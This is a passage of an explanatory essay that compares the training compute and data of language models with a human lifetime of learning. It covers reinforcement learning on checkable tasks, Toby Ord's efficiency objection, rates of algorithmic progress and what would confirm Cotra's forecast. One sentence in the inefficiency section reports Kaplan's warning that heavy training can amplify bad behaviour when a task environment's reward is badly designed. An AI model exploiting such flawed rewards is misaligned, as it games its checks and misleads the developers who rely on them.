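1. The network uses about 450 billion parameters for each token and learns from 60 tokens per parameter. That makes 2.7 × 10^13 tokens, or roughly 2 × 10^13 words at three-quarters of a word per token.
2. Dividing by 10^8 to 10^9 words gives an experience ratio of 20,000 to 200,000.
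3. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP per word and 7 × 10^25 FLOP in total.
4. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 18 years, or between 6 × 10^14 and 6 × 10^15 for every word the person meets. Per word, the network does between 1/160 and 1/1,600 as much.
5. The product of the two factors is a compute ratio of about 130.

OpenAI Five had an experience ratio of 39,000, but its network did only about 1/20,000 of a brain's computation for the same amount of play, so its compute ratio was just 1.9. The language model's network is much closer to a brain in computation, yet its experience ratio was at least half of OpenAI Five's and may have been several times larger. Cotra's thousandfold increase assumed this combination of a large network and a large experience ratio. She appears to have been right that larger models would use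 more data, at least given how companies have chosen to train them.

Developers had little reason to limit the amount of training text, as with play, so the experience ratio reflects how much they used rather than the minimum needed. A model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its 20 trillion words, and no person learns all of these.

Words are also only a small part of human experience. Jacob Cannell, whose ranking of brains and machines appears above, estimates that a person takes in about 10^16 bits by age 30, mostly through the eyes. If each token counts for as many bits as he used for GPT-3, then 2.7 × 10^13 tokens come to 4.5 × 10^14 bits, about a twentieth of the human total. Most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much people have to learn from. Still, a count of words alone can't establish that people learn from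 less data than models do.

### Reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check

Language models now go through a stage of reinforcement learning that closely resembles the training of the game-playing systems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes this stage from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning follows pretraining and teaches the model, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

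With mathematics and programming, the loop is simple:

1. The developer chooses a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with automatic tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, often with thousands of words of reasoning before the answer.
3. A program checks each result and gives a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Training makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely.

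A proof checker or a set of tests shows whether an answer is correct, much as the final score in Go shows who won. Training doesn't require tree search, and OpenAI Five didn't use it either. The largest difference from AlphaZero, which began with random moves, is that a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and solves some of the problems on its first try.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually full details of R1-Zero, a 2025 model that learned to reason in this way. Its reinforcement learning ran for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 33% utilisation, the total would be 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is often three or four times lower in this kind of training, because generating text leaves chips partly idle, so the total may be as low as 3 × 10^22 FLOP. This range is similar to the compute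 used to train AlphaZero and AlphaStar, and is about 0.8 to 3.3 times the brain computation in 10,000 hours of practice. Pretraining the underlying model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at least 27 times more than the reinforcement learning.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, was much larger for Grok 4. xAI indicated that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, which used 100,000 H100 chips. Three months at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. An equally long period of reinforcement learning, at the lower utilisation, would add about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total close to Epoch AI's estimate. If these figures are roughly right, the reinforcement learning alone took several hundred times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero's longer run.

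#### Does the inefficiency matter?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning wastes a great deal of computation. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt can run to thousands or even millions of tokens, and the model learns only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimated that a model can therefore learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than in pretraining.

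The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel added that the model usually receives less than one bit. A result carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, each result carries 0.011 bits on average. Self-play largely avoids this because a program's opponent is always about as strong as it is, so it wins around half its games. Mathematics and programming problems don't adjust automatically to the model's ability, so developers have to keep finding ones of the right difficulty.

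The best defense of the method is that it has worked. 机器之心 reports figures that Kaplan used to compare several OpenAI models on pretraining loss and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

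The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning and scored far higher than the other one. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than all three but scored 12 points below o3. The capability scores of three successive Claude Sonnet models also rose, from 130 to 140.5, with no change in loss. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index rose by 14 points a year after the first models trained this way appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

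Counting bits treats all information as equally useful, which may be why it predicts the results so poorly. Much of what a model learns from text concerns names, phrasing and other details that don't affect whether it can fix a program. A reward carries very little information, but all of it is about success at the task. The model also has much less left to learn from rewards if pretraining has already given it most of the skills it needs.

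Ord's objection has more force for long tasks. If each attempt takes a day, a day's work yields at most one bit of information, and the model might need thousands of attempts. So the poor efficiency has mattered little for mathematics and code but could matter a great deal for running a company. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says Anthropic trains its models on thousands of different task environments, and warns that heavy training can amplify bad behaviour if even one of them has a badly designed reward. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules fully define winning.

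An inefficient training process can also produce an efficient learner. GPT-6 Astra, for example, practiced far more than any person could before it learned new games so quickly. Evolution, similarly, was an inefficient process that produced children who learn efficiently. Forecasters who count only the experience used in training will miss the learning a model does after training, which is closer to what they want to compare with a person's learning.

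### Why a compute ratio needs a date

Cotra's figure of 10^27 FLOP assumed the algorithms of 2020 plus a few years' further work. Converting it to a later date requires knowing how quickly the compute needed for the same result falls. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks her estimate of this rate was her main mistake. The researcher Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023, and Alexander relies on a 2025 assessment of it by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data and its projections for the next few years.

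| Yearly growth | Forecast | Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest runs | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Improvement in algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together ("effective compute") | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Over five years, the difference in the bottom row compounds to a factor of about 230. This is a factor of about 65 from faster algorithmic progress, multiplied by 3.5 from extra compute. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

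Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's result for AlexNet, which amounts to a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She then reduced the rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a general ability that nobody can measure yet. Alexander argues that she should have raised it instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while the most advanced models left more room for progress. Cotra said she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

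In 2022, before the data came in, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model's forecast was too confident because it treated algorithmic progress as a fixed number instead of a range. By contrast, Alexander found that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

If the computation needed for a task falls by a factor of three each year, a thousandfold excess over the human figure disappears in a little over six years. At Cotra's rate, it would take 26 years. A task that needed 10^27 FLOP in 2020 would need about 1.4 × 10^24 in 2026 at the faster rate and 2 × 10^26 at the slower one. The claim that machines need a thousand times as much computation as people could therefore be true in 2020 and false in 2026, even if what people and machines have to learn stayed the same.

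Laws that set a fixed compute threshold have the same difficulty. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier systems, as 机器之心 notes, and many of Anthropic's best models now fall below that. The company has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026.

The figure of 3.0 is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses evidence that many improvements work better in larger training runs. In his invented example, a new network design saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 75% at 10^25 FLOP. If real improvements behave like this, a rate measured on the largest models would overstate how much the compute needed to train small ones has fallen. It shouldn't be applied to AlphaGo's training run, for instance, and may be too high even at 10^24 FLOP.

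Other evidence suggests that progress has been at least as fast for the largest models. Some of the Claude models that led the field in 2026 used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, though part of that difference may come from differences between the two companies rather than progress over time. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run. The developer would still need a huge amount of compute for experiments and for generating training data, which the compute ratio doesn't count.

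### What would confirm or refute Cotra's increase

The table shows how much compute recent training runs would have needed with 2020 algorithms, first assuming Cotra's rate of progress and then Crox's.

| Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes, brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2020 equivalent at 1.3 times a year | 2020 equivalent at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
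| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 2 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^29 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 100 | Under 5 × 10^26 | Under 7 × 10^28 |
| Fable 5.0 (2026), Nesov's figure | 3 × 10^26 | 300 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^29 |

The largest runs have only just reached Cotra's median of 10^27 at her rate, but at Crox's rate they passed it by a factor of 100 or more, and also passed the 10^28 she reached after accounting for AlphaStar. If no existing model can transform the economy, that is some evidence that even a thousandfold increase was too small, but not strong evidence, because her distribution covered many orders of magnitude.

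A much better test is a few years away. Cotra's next hypothesis, a brain-sized network that gets feedback about every half-minute, has a median of 10^31 FLOP, which the largest runs would reach in about two years at Crox's rate of growth in effective compute. If transformative AI appears before then, the lifetime anchor with a large increase will have been closer than any of her other hypotheses, although she gave it a weight of only 5%. If runs go well past 10^31 FLOP without producing such a system, there will be little reason to favor the lifetime anchor.

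Forecasters can also look at how models progress from short tasks to long ones. The lifetime anchor implies that a system which is good at hour-long tasks should be able to manage month-long projects without enormously more training, as people do. The neural network hypotheses imply that training compute must rise with the horizon. In 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the best public models could succeed 80% of the time at tasks of a little over an hour. Alexander considers the half-minute horizon already ruled out, since models can do most tasks that take people seconds. He also thinks a year is too long, because people can almost always divide a year's work into shorter parts.

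A model capable of transforming the economy could exist for some time before its effects appeared in economic statistics, so slow growth alone wouldn't count against the anchor. Tests on real jobs, like Epoch AI's, measure capability more directly. Interpreting the outcome also depends on the brain's computing rate. If that rate is 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, a level the largest training runs have only recently reached. The failure of smaller runs to produce transformative AI would then be no evidence on whether machines need more computation than people.
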